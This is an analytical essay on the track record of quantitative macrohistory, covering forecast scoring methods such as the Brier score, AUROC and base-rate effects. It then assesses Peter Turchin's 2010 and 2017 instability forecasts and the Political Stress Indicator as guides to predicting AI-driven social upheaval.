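# What the track record of quantitative macrohistory says about forecasting AI-driven social upheaval

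## How forecasts of upheaval are made and scored

Quantitative macrohistory uses data and mathematical models to study revolutions, riots, civil wars and the breakdown of states. Most researchers in the field try to explain such events after the fact, but some also publish forecasts, and a number of these are now old enough to check. Their accuracy can help readers judge a newer prediction. Some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to destroy jobs on a large scale, with riots or worse to follow.

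Nobody has a long record of forecasting upheaval caused by AI. The nearest substitute is the record of people who forecast the same kinds of event from other causes, but it is useful only if we know which part of the prediction it covers.

### Three links, three forecasts

A forecast of "AI-driven social upheaval" combines several claims, each of which can fail separately. AI systems must become capable enough, and employers must adopt them widely enough, to cause labour disruption, meaning large losses of jobs, pay or entry-level openings within a few years. That disruption must then lead to social unrest, meaning protests, riots and strikes. Finally, the unrest must grow into an instability onset, which is the first year of a civil war, an adverse regime change (such as a coup against a democracy or the collapse of central authority) or a mass killing by a state.

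Each link needs its own forecast and its own evidence, because a forecaster can be right about job losses and still badly wrong about whether the government survives. Likewise, a model's success at ranking countries by their risk of civil war is no evidence that it can predict how many accountants will lose their jobs. The probability also falls quickly as links are added. In an invented example, a country has a 50% chance of labour disruption, a 30% chance of serious unrest if the disruption comes, and a 5% chance of an instability onset if the unrest comes. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.75%.

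A riot in a year of AI layoffs may be about fuel prices or a police shooting, so confirming a forecast that AI will *cause* riots takes more evidence than confirming a forecast that riots will happen.

### Pressures and triggers

Researchers who study revolutions often distinguish a pressure, a slowly building condition that makes upheaval more likely, from a trigger, the sudden event that sets it off. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, take the distinction from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up along a fault for a long time before something releases it. Turchin and Korotayev consider specific triggers hard and perhaps impossible to predict, but think pressures change slowly enough to forecast. They also hold that pent-up pressure produces many of the triggers.

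Separating pressures from triggers is sensible, but no one can disprove a forecast of pressure that has no time limit, since its author can always explain a quiet year by saying that the trigger has not come yet. AI could also create either one. A gradual closing of entry-level jobs to graduates would be a pressure, while one large employer dismissing half its staff in one morning might be a trigger.

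After the Arab uprisings of 2010–11, researchers tested several forecasting methods on the episode. The uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010, after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire to protest his treatment by officials. Within about three months, protests had spread to Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. Protesters forced out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt by mid-February 2011, and civil wars followed in Libya, Syria and Yemen.

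The most ambitious attempt to forecast pressures comes from cliodynamics, the study of history with mathematical models tested on quantitative data. Peter Turchin set out the case for it in *Toward Cliodynamics* (2011), in answer to the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper had argued that a predictive science of history is impossible because new knowledge changes the course of history and nobody can predict future discoveries. Turchin largely concedes the point about the future but replies that science uses prediction mainly to test theories. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere and still cannot forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead. That reply may justify cliodynamics as a science, but it is much less help to anyone who wants a forecast about AI, because AI's effects on society start with the kind of discoveries Popper said nobody can predict.

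### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast can be scored if it specifies an event, a place, a date and a probability, such as "a 20% chance of a riot over AI layoffs in France before the end of 2028." The forecaster also has to define the event. The Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which Turchin and Korotayev use, defines a riot as any violent demonstration or clash of more than 100 citizens involving physical force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) defines a civil war as fighting that involves the state and causes at least 1,000 deaths in all, at a rate of at least 100 a year. It dates the onset to the first year with at least 100 deaths.

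Forecasters often leave out the probability. Turchin's 2010 forecast of "growing instability" in the United States and Western Europe specified the decade but called the instability "likely" without giving a probability. Without one, a reader can't tell a bold forecast from a safe one. Even with one, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Scoring therefore requires many forecasts and a baseline to compare them with.

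Forecasts can be compared with the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general, or with a no-change forecast, which predicts that the next period will look like the last one. The no-change forecast is hard to beat for armed conflict. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, predicted that countries at civil war this year would be at civil war next year, and found that this rule caught a very high share of war years with few false alarms. However, the rule cannot predict a country's first war.

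### The Brier score and calibration

The commonest score for probabilities goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. In the version most people now use, the scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages over all the forecasts:

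Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a general strike a 70% chance, and it happens. The error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The same forecaster gives a riot 20% and the fall of the government 60%, and neither happens, for errors of 0.04 and 0.36. The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores run from 0 to 2.)

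Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Forecasting only 0% or 100% hurts a forecaster's score unless they are accurate enough to justify that certainty, because confident misses are penalized heavily. A forecaster with no skill does best by giving the base rate every time. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they contained real information.

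Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way and found that rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but not at the stated rates, and advised adjusting the scale. However, a forecaster who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

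### AUROC

Conflict researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a random case with the event a higher risk than a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The curve plots the share of real events the model catches against the share of quiet cases it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold is lowered.

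The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it ignores calibration. A model that gives two countries risks of 90% and 45% scores the same as one that gives them 9% and 4.5%. The score also depends heavily on which cases are included. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) built a monthly model that used only the time since a country's last violence. Its AUROC was 0.92 across all countries, but 0.53 among countries with no battle death for at least ten years, which is not reliably better than guessing. The overall figure was high because almost 90% of outbreaks in their data occurred in countries where violence had recently stopped. Adding newspaper text raised the score for the long-peaceful countries to 0.79. For forecasts of AI-driven upheaval in a country with decades of domestic peace, the relevant score is the one for long-peaceful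 countries.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Instability onsets are rare. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 of them in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1955 and 2003, a rate of 1.9%. At that rate, 1,000 country-years would include about 19 that lead to an onset and 981 stable ones. A model that classified 80% of each group correctly would catch about 15 of the 19 onsets and wrongly flag about 196 of the stable cases.

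| | Onset follows | No onset follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 196 | 211 |
| No alarm | 4 | 785 | 789 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

Of 211 alarms, 15 are right, or about 7%. Real results are similar. When Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on the years 1995 to 2004, it flagged 18 of 21 onsets and raised 233 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms were right.

A model can therefore be over 80% accurate even though 93% of its alarms are false. Accuracy is a poor guide here anyway, because a forecaster who never predicts an onset is right 98.1% of the time.

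The alarms are still useful. In the example, a country with an alarm has a 7% chance of an onset, roughly fifteen times the chance of about 0.5% for a country without one. That is a good reason to watch the first country more closely, but not to announce that its government will fall. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the real onsets. Mueller and Rauh estimate that catching about 90% of civil war outbreaks means issuing some 12 warnings for each correct one.

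The AUROC obscures this problem because it divides the false alarms by the large number of quiet cases, and 196 out of 981 looks tolerable. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends a graph that shows what share of the alarms are right when the data are this lopsided.

The Brier score also has trouble with rare events. Forecasting the 1.9% base rate for every country-year scores 0.0186, and forecasting that onsets never happen scores 0.0190, which is barely worse. If the model in the table gives 7.2% to each country with an alarm and 0.5% to each country without one, it scores 0.0179, only 4% better than the base rate. Overconfidence affects the score much more. Treating each alarm as a certainty raises it to 0.200, more than ten times the base-rate score.

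The 1.9% base rate is a world average and may be wrong for the countries in the AI debate. Goldstone and colleagues' list of onsets includes France in 1958 and the United Kingdom in 1971, but few other rich democracies and not the United States. If the true rate for such countries were 0.5%, only about 2% of the same 80% model's alarms would be correct.

### Tests on the past and tests on the future

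A good score means more if the forecaster could not have known the answer. The easiest test to arrange is retrodiction, which checks a theory against past events that were not used to build it. Turchin says it should start with two theories that disagree about whether some quantity was rising or falling in a past society, and historians should then search the archives to find out. The test is fair if done in that order. But people who build theories about revolutions usually already know when the revolutions happened, and readers rarely see the versions of a theory that failed.

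In a stricter, out-of-sample test, the researcher fits the model on one part of the data and scores it on data not used in the fitting. For their 2021 paper, Mueller and Rauh trained their model on everything up to a given month, forecast the next month, added the new data and repeated the process from 2005 to 2020. Even this method can overstate a model's accuracy, because a researcher may try many designs and publish the one that did best on the held-back years. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so a "2005" economic series downloaded today may contain information that nobody had in 2005.

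A live forecast, published before the event and scored afterwards, closes most of these gaps. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has described a competition in which teams submitted conflict forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021, then still in the future, along with "back-casts" for 2017 to 2019. The organisers asked for both to expose models that had only fitted past data. Live tests can also run for much longer. PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* checked predictions from 2011 against the conflicts of 2010 to 2018. It found that they were reasonably accurate for major armed conflict, were worse for low-level conflict, and missed some important regional shifts. The drawback of such a long test is that the answer took nine years.

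Because forecasts take time to resolve, people are tempted to test AI forecasters on past events instead, where the answers are far more likely to leak into the test. A language model's training data may include reports of the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also describes subtler leaks. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, an association that could only have come from the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The question itself can also reveal the answer. If a test given in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled before 2026.

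When a model is tested on past events, even partial knowledge of the outcomes from its training data, known as leakage, can greatly improve its score. Suppose that without leakage a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier error of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from memorising the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result and also shows that the usual check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after the date on which its training data end, does not work. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison, between older and newer questions, for five leading models, but used only questions settled after that date, so that no model could have memorised an answer.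 Four of the five still showed the pattern that the check treats as leakage, because a model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie would keep tests on past events, but only with an outside reference, such as a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

Live scoring can also make one lucky guess look like skill when many questions depend on the same outcome, and forecasts about AI are especially exposed to this problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who faces an evenly matched presidential election, assumes one candidate will win, and answers every question about 2025 politics accordingly. Half the time, this forecaster will look brilliant. Questions about AI are linked in the same way, since layoffs, strikes and election results may all depend on how fast the technology improves. If fifty correct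 answers all followed from one guess about the pace of AI, they are closer to one success than to fifty.

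## Turchin's 2010 forecast for the United States and Western Europe

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked a number of scientists, including Peter Turchin, what they expected of the coming decade. Turchin was a biologist who had moved from modelling animal and plant populations to modelling history. In a letter that *Nature* printed that February, he called "growing instability" likely in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. According to *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning*, a 2025 interview, Turchin expected unrest to spike around 2020 because of economic inequality, rising public debt and elite overproduction, which means that more people hold or seek elite positions than there are positions.

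Turchin gave no probability, set no threshold for "growing", and didn't say which events would count as instability or which data would settle the question. His forecast covered the United States and all of Western Europe in one sentence. If there were peaceful marches but no revolution, a supporter could call the forecast right and a critic could call it wrong.

Accounts of the forecast also give different dates. A summary on Arthur Dahl's blog, last updated in 2013, puts the peak of instability in 2020. In January 2017 Turchin, in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, described it as a prediction about the 2020s. In 2020, Turchin and Korotayev evaluated it over the decade from 2010 to 2020. After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd that year, setting off protests across the United States, Chan (2020), in the *Time* article *This Scientist Predicted 2020 Would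 Bring Major Upheaval*, presented it as a forecast of that single year. The versions are compatible if unrest rises in the 2010s and peaks in the 2020s, but having several versions makes it easier to count the forecast as correct.

Turchin published his equations only after the letter. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls gathering American data from about 2006 and having a complete computer model by early 2010, but says *Nature* had no room for it. Turchin (2013) gave the full description in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*. The paper's curve of political stress stops in 2012. Its outlook to 2020 is verbal and says that demand for labour would stay flat, the number of Americans in their twenties would grow until 2017 or 2018, and the pressures would therefore keep rising. The published record does not show what the 2010 version of the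 model contained. Since only the letter was demonstrably written in advance, the equations are best read as a later account of the reasoning behind it.

### The Political Stress Indicator

The reasoning comes from structural-demographic theory, which holds that instability grows from falling popular welfare, competition among elites and a weakening state. Goldstone, who first proposed the theory, combined these pressures into a single number to study the English Civil War. This is the Political Stress Indicator (PSI), written Ψ. Turchin's version multiplies three terms:

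Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Term | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mobilization Potential (MMP) | (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A₂₀₋₂₉ | w: workers' wage divided by GDP per person; N_urb/N: share of the population living in cities; A₂₀₋₂₉: share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite Mobilization Potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε: average elite income divided by GDP per person; E: number of elites; N: population; s: government posts per person |
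| State Fiscal Distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × D | Y/G: national debt divided by GDP; D: share of people who distrust the government |

The first term rises when workers' pay grows more slowly than the economy. It also rises with the share of people who live in cities and the share in their twenties, because city-dwellers are easier to organise than scattered villagers and people in their twenties are easier to radicalise. The second term covers competition for money, through ε, and for government office, through the number of elites per post. For distrust, Turchin used the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they trust Washington only "some of the time" or never. Both Pew's series and the modern PSI begin in 1958.

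Because the terms multiply, doubling the debt ratio doubles Ψ at any given values of the other inputs. The scale of Ψ is arbitrary. Only relative changes matter, so Turchin drops s if it is constant. No value of Ψ therefore corresponds to a riot or to a 20% chance of one, and the paper gives no method for converting the index into a probability.

Turchin took most of the inputs from official statistics or surveys, but calculated the two elite quantities from wages. Writing e for elites as a share of the population (E/N), the equation for elite numbers is:

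de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

The left side is the yearly change in e. On the right, w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people fall out of the elite as climb into it, and μ₀ sets how strongly elite numbers respond to the relative wage. The idea is that when pay lags behind economic growth, employers keep a larger surplus, and a larger number of ambitious commoners get rich on it. Turchin set w₀ to 1 and μ₀ to 0.1. With those settings, a relative wage held at 0.9 adds about 0.011 to e each year. If e starts at 1, a 20% rise takes 18 years.

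Elite income follows from the same wage. Turchin assumes that elites share whatever the economy produces beyond workers' pay. Dividing that surplus by the number of elites, and then by GDP per person, gives:

ε = (1 − wλ)/e

Here λ is the share of the population in work, about 0.5. The top of the fraction is the portion of the economy left over for elites, and the bottom is the number of people sharing it.

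### A worked example

If urbanization, age structure, debt, distrust and the number of government posts stay constant, Ψ changes only with 1/w and e/ε. In this example, w = 1, e = 1 and λ = 0.5 at the start. The relative wage w then falls by 10%, and after that elite numbers e rise by 20%.

| | w | e | 1/w | ε | e/ε | Ψ | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
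| Wage falls 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 2.02 | +1% |
| Elites then grow 20% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 2.62 | 2.91 | +45% |

The pay cut makes workers angrier, which raises the first term by 11%, but it also leaves more money for elites to share, which calms them and lowers the second term by 9%, so the two effects nearly cancel. Even halving the relative wage raises Ψ by only a third if the number of elites doesn't change. If w starts above 1, a fall towards 1 lowers Ψ.

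Elite numbers have a much larger effect because they enter Ψ twice. More elites mean more rivals for each office and a smaller share of the surplus for each elite. Substituting the formula for ε turns e/ε into e²/(1 − wλ), so a 20% rise in e multiplies Ψ by 1.44.

In this model, a wage shock affects the PSI mainly through the slow growth in elite numbers that follows over roughly two decades. The PSI is therefore poorly suited to timing the effects of a sudden collapse in pay, whether from AI or anything else. The forecast also depends heavily on those elite numbers, which Turchin simulated.

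### Does the United States have a surplus elite?

In the simulation, American elites roughly triple as a share of the population after 1980. Turchin checked this against the share of households that were rich. Between 1983 and 2007, the share worth more than $1 million (in 1995 dollars) roughly doubled, from 2.9% to 6.3%, and the share worth more than $5 million roughly quadrupled, from 0.29% to 1.26%. The simulated increase falls between the two.

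Turchin's second check was the number of candidates for Congress, which rose from 1,424 in 2000 to 2,205 in 2010. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the increase came in a single election. There were only 1,545 candidates in 2008, and by 2012 the number had fallen to 1,962.

Growth in the number of rich people does not necessarily create a surplus elite. In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin shifts between two definitions of the elite and that neither works. If "elite" means anyone with a degree, a surplus should leave graduates unable to earn a comfortable living, and Mounk finds little sign of that. The median American household has an income of $80,610, compared with $117,600 for those with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment among recent graduates is about 5%. Half of new graduates start in jobs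 that don't need a degree, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York finds Americans no more likely to be underemployed than three decades ago. Mounk contrasts this with South Korea in 1960, where law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb.

On a narrower definition, the elite are people in scarce, prestigious positions such as professorships and elected offices. Mounk accepts that far more people want these positions than can have them, but says this has always been true. New history PhDs outnumbered academic jobs about as badly in the 1970s as they do now, and people who miss out usually find decent work elsewhere. Mounk adds that failed academics did not lead the movement that has most changed American politics, Donald Trump's, whose new voters are mostly working-class people fed up with the elite.

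In his book *End Times*, Turchin cites the rise in candidates who spend at least $1 million of their own money on a campaign, from one in the whole of the 1990s to 36 in 2020. A reviewer in Compact thinks this could equally show that the rich have more ways into politics, since they no longer need donors or party bosses. Some elite positions, such as Senate seats, are fixed in number, but the economy can always create more chief executives and lobbyists.

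Turchin has a partial answer to the point about graduates. In the model, average elite income falls after 1990 even as the few at the top get further ahead, so a comfortable median income is compatible with a large and resentful lower tier. In a November 2025 essay (listed in Turchin, *Work on Political Instability*), he attributes Zohran Mamdani's victory in the New York mayoral election largely to young people with degrees who earn barely enough to live on, but this is only one election in an expensive city. If resentment depends on what people expected to earn, the theory needs a measure of expectations, which the PSI lacks.

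Mounk's evidence on underemployment is more damaging, because elite overproduction should have made underemployment rise. Turchin's figures show that the number of wealthy Americans grew, but not that they ran short of positions. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by measuring the elite term directly, as *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) does for Poland. The dispute has spread to France, where *Le Monde* set out sociologists' objections to the thesis in October 2026. Turchin used the article to reject one conclusion that people draw from the thesis, that universities should admit fewer students.

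### The 2020 assessment

A forecast can come true even if one of its causes is mismeasured. Turchin and Korotayev tested the outcome using counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts political events from news reports in more than 200 countries. The archive defines a demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people to oppose the government or its policies. The counts run from 1946 to 2018. Turchin and Korotayev finished the first version of the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the Floyd protests.

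In the United States both series peaked in the late 1960s, then stayed low until 2010. Turchin and Korotayev estimate that the yearly number of events then rose about tenfold in each series. Britain followed a similar path after a peak in the 1980s, and the curves for France, Italy and Spain also turned up after 2010. The paper leaves out Germany because unification in 1990 complicates its figures. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the prediction "was accurate".

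Turchin was right about the direction, which was not obvious in 2010. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and Turchin and Korotayev point out that Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues at length that violence has declined, came out a year after the letter. A forecast of no change would have been wrong. If we read "likely" as 70%, Turchin's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

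However, this is only one forecast, and Turchin helped to assess it. He and Korotayev chose the archive and the two measures ten years after the letter. They chose mild measures because coups, purges and revolutions are so rare in rich democracies that there is little to count, but the theory is mainly about revolutions, civil wars and state breakdown. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s peak. In Britain, riots outnumbered demonstrations by about two to one in the early 1980s, but demonstrations outnumbered riots in the 2010s. The assessment therefore supports a forecast of more social unrest, most of it peaceful, but it is not evidence that the PSI can predict an instability onset.

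The forecast for Western Europe had even less support. Turchin built the 2010 model for the United States alone. Other researchers published a British model in 2017, when most of the decade had passed, and in 2020 there was still no fitted model for France, Italy or Spain. Nobody had shown that stress was rising in those countries, but their unrest rose at about the same time. This suggests a common cause at least as strongly as it suggests that the theory applies widely, which is how Turchin and Korotayev interpret it. All five countries had just been through the 2008 financial crisis, and protesters in one country could watch protesters in another. If one shock raised unrest in all five, they count as one success for the forecast rather than five. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the PSI leaves out influences from abroad and that countries in a connected world are not independent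 cases.

The counts are also questionable. When Turchin (2020) posted the charts on a blog that June, one reader asked why the American line was nearly flat around 2003, when huge crowds had marched against the invasion of Iraq. The archive counts events rather than people, so a march of half a million adds no more than a gathering of 100. The reader also asked whether the archive misses older protests because old newspapers are harder to search. Turchin replied by naming the archive. The 2020 paper compares the archive's American riots with a separate database that Turchin had compiled. The broad trends agree, but the comparison ends in 2010, so it does not cover the forecast period.

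We know that unrest rose, but not whether the stress behind it rose as the model projected, because Turchin and Korotayev did not recalculate the PSI from actual US wages, debt and trust for 2012 to 2020. Their chart shows only the projected values for those years.

### The fifty-year cycle

In *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, Turchin found that political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Adding fifty years to the last peak is a simpler way to arrive at around 2020 as the date of the next.

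Turchin calls this the fathers-and-sons cycle. In the version quoted on the blog Isegoria, one generation responds to injustice with violence. Its children, who have lived with the consequences, keep the peace, and its grandchildren, who have not, turn to violence again. Turchin sees a similar rhythm in ancient Rome and in medieval and early modern England, France and Russia, but reports that it does not appear in Chinese records (Turchin 2012). In the United States, the peak due around 1820 never came, which leaves three peaks and a gap as thin evidence for a law.

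The cycle lies outside structural-demographic theory, as Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge. They left it out of the assessment to keep the model simple, and because they understood the 2010 forecast to rest on that model alone. In their view, the cycle only adds to a rise that the PSI already predicted. But the cycle makes the forecast's success harder to interpret, because someone who knew nothing about elite overproduction could have predicted trouble around 2020 by counting forward in 50-year steps. Turchin and Korotayev warn against this kind of counting, but they also write that peaceful spells of 25 to 50 years have given way to violent ones in every case studied in detail so far. Someone applying that rule in 2010 would have predicted a rise without any figures for wages, elites or debt.

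The 1960s are a better test of the PSI because the index and the fifty-year cycle disagree about that decade. The late 1960s brought the largest wave of American riots between 1946 and 2010, but Turchin estimates that the PSI began to climb only after 1980. The index did not rise before the one big peak in the years it covers before the forecast, so the explanation for that peak has to come from the cycle. The two agree for the 2010s, so that decade cannot show which of them predicts unrest.

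### The 2017 thresholds and the record to 2026

Turchin later made a forecast that could fail. In January 2017, after readers challenged him to be more precise, he set two thresholds using his own database of American political violence, which includes only events in which someone died. He forecast more than 100 such events and more than five deaths per million people over five years in the 2020s. He expected the wave to be worse than the one around 1970 and perhaps as bad as the one around 1920. Referring to structural-demographic theory (SDT), he wrote, "If violence doesn't exceed these thresholds by 2025, then SDT is wrong."

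In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) declared the prediction fulfilled because the latest five-year count had "just exceeded 100 events". The article does not mention the threshold for deaths.

The list is public, so anyone can check both figures. The latest 100 entries in Seshat's *US Political Violence Database* run from October 2020 to July 2025, a little under five years, so the count passes the first threshold. Those entries record 353 deaths, or roughly one per million in a country of about 340 million people. This is below the second threshold, because Turchin said the theory required five per million, or about 1,700 deaths.

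The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Research Tells Us about Political Violence* gives a similar rate of one American death from political violence since 2020 for every 1.08 million people, based on figures from ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflict worldwide. That is one of the highest rates among rich democracies but still far below the threshold.

In 2017 Turchin warned that the death rate is unstable, since one large bombing can cause a spike, and that modern surgery saves people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. Both points are reasonable, but he knew them when he set the number, and better surgery would have to explain a fivefold shortfall in deaths. Under the rule in his 2017 post, the theory failed one of its two tests.

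The test it passed is less impressive given the events it counts. Of the 100 entries, 86 are "terrorism", which the database defines as one or a few people trying to kill many members of a social category. The category can be a race or a government, but also a school, a business or "society as a whole", so most of the entries are shootings, including the massacre at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, and a workplace shooting in San Jose, California. Sixteen entries are labelled as school, education or workplace attacks and only 21 as racial, ethnic, political or anti-government, although many entries, including the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, have no label. Two entries, a day apart, appear to record the same shooting in Jacksonville, Florida.

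A reader named Mike Alexander anticipated this in a comment under the 2017 post. He noted that most recent entries in the database were rampage shootings and estimated that these alone were already occurring about 70 times every five years, so the threshold of 100 was much closer than it looked. Seshat, the historical databank that hosts the list, also describes the entries for 2010 to 2025 as unfinished and invites readers to suggest missing events. Many recent entries come from ACLED or from an Associated Press database of mass killings that starts in 2006. Researchers have no equivalent sources for 1920 or 1970, so comparisons with those peaks make the present look relatively more violent than it is.

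These events also fit the theory poorly. In a 2017 reply to another reader, Turchin described political instability as "group-based violence" and said that crime between individuals has quite different causes. Groups carried out the attacks in only seven of the 100 entries, five riots and two lynchings. Turchin acknowledges that individuals account for most of the current violence and treats this as an interesting new observation, but his theory of mass mobilisation and rival elites did not predict a wave of lone gunmen.

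Researchers outside Turchin's group agree that political violence has risen. *Political Violence Overview 2026* (Kleinfeld, 2026) cites data from START, a terrorism research centre, showing that attacks and other targeted violence rose by 34.5% between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. The attackers have no common cause. The tally in *Political violence in the US is rising* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026) includes 21 plots and attacks aimed at Republican politicians, 10 at Democratic ones and 32 linked to antisemitism. After the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, ACLED's head, Clionadh Raleigh, told ASIS International that the killing continued a trend of attacks by lone individuals and did not mark the start of organised political conflict.

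Kleinfeld's description gives Turchin's broad definition some support. She finds that today's assassins often resemble school shooters more than the militants of the 1960s, and that many are angry about things that don't divide left from right, such as corporations or AI. If she is right, political killings are harder to distinguish from rampages than they used to be. But narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Global Issues' *Politically Motivated Murders Across the United States* (2025) reports a US government-funded count of 520 people killed by far-right extremists and 78 by far-left ones since 1990. That is fewer than 20 a year, compared with more than 70 a year in Turchin's list.

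Public support for political violence has not risen steadily either. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, a national survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, found that support fell between 2022 and 2023 and barely changed in the election year of 2024. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* argues that current levels of political violence are far below those of America's worst periods, but that the trends resemble the beginnings of those periods. The second claim is close to Turchin's own and has the same weakness as any forecast of pressure that doesn't give a date.

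Turchin now claims more than the data show. In a November 2025 interview listed in his topic archive, he said that the United States was in the middle of a revolution, and in March 2026 he published an "interim assessment" of it. After violence in Paris in October 2026, French commentators applied his theory to their own country, and an editorial in *Le Point* said that he had understood the causes. The fact that a riot occurred in France, or a shooting in the United States, does not show that elite overproduction caused it.

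Turchin's team is now adapting the theory to twelve present-day countries and plans to publish each model's forecasts for the coming decades. If the team also publishes in advance the thresholds, the probabilities and a fixed list of which events count, and includes some countries where it expects calm, those forecasts will test the theory far better than the 2010 letter could.

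## Structural-demographic theory applied to other countries and past crises

Turchin's 2010 forecast is mainly a test of structural-demographic theory in one country over one decade. Goldstone built the theory to explain revolutions and rebellions in Europe and Asia between about 1600 and 1850, and other researchers have since applied it to societies from ancient Rome to modern Chile. If the theory works in those places, that is more reason to trust it in new ones.

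### The English Civil War

As a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1970s, Jack Goldstone wanted to know why revolutions come in clusters, as they did in the mid-17th century and around 1800. In *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017), he recalls finding a possible cause by accident, when the only teaching job left one autumn was on a course about American families. The course covered the baby boom, which had crowded universities and the job market before the protests of the 1960s. Goldstone reasoned that larger and longer population growth could do much more damage to a farming economy.

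He tested the idea in detail on England, where historians had just reconstructed the population from parish registers. In his account, a growing population raises prices and rents and lowers wages. Labourers move to towns, where they are easier to organise. Some families get rich on the higher rents and look for offices and honours to match their wealth, but the government can't afford to create enough of them. Its traditional taxes have not kept up with inflation, so the king looks for new revenue and quarrels with the elites who would have to pay it.

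Goldstone collected figures on population, prices, wages, towns, age structure, university enrolment, elite mobility and royal finances, and combined measures of the three pressures into the first version of the Political Stress Indicator (PSI). The index was low and stable before the 17th century, rose sharply to a peak in 1640–1660, and then fell. The peak closely matches the period between the start of the civil war in 1642 and the return of the monarchy in 1660.

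The theory also explains why supporters of the king and of Parliament came from the same regions, the same classes and sometimes the same families. This overlap is hard to reconcile with a war between classes or regions, but it makes sense if members of the elite were competing with each other for advancement.

However, a close match is less impressive when the person building the index already knows the date of the war. Specialists also disputed the inputs. Roger Schofield, an expert on Tudor finances, disagreed with Goldstone about 16th-century inflation and state revenue. Lawrence Stone, whose work on the growing number of would-be elites had anticipated part of the argument, wrote a damning review of Goldstone's subsequent book.

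The early theory also conflicts with its modern version. Goldstone saw the pressures he was looking for in 1960s America, but in Turchin's version of the index, American stress began to rise only after 1980.

### The later cases

Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) extended the theory to other countries. He says the index identified the timing of the French Revolution and of the European revolutions of 1830 and 1848, and that the broader theory explained crises in China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire. Turchin and Korotayev include these in a 21-entry table of crises that structural-demographic researchers have studied.

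| Researchers | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstone, in the 1991 book | 6 | English Civil War, French Revolution, fall of China's Ming dynasty, Ottoman crisis of the 17th century, European revolutions of 1848–49, Tokugawa Japan |
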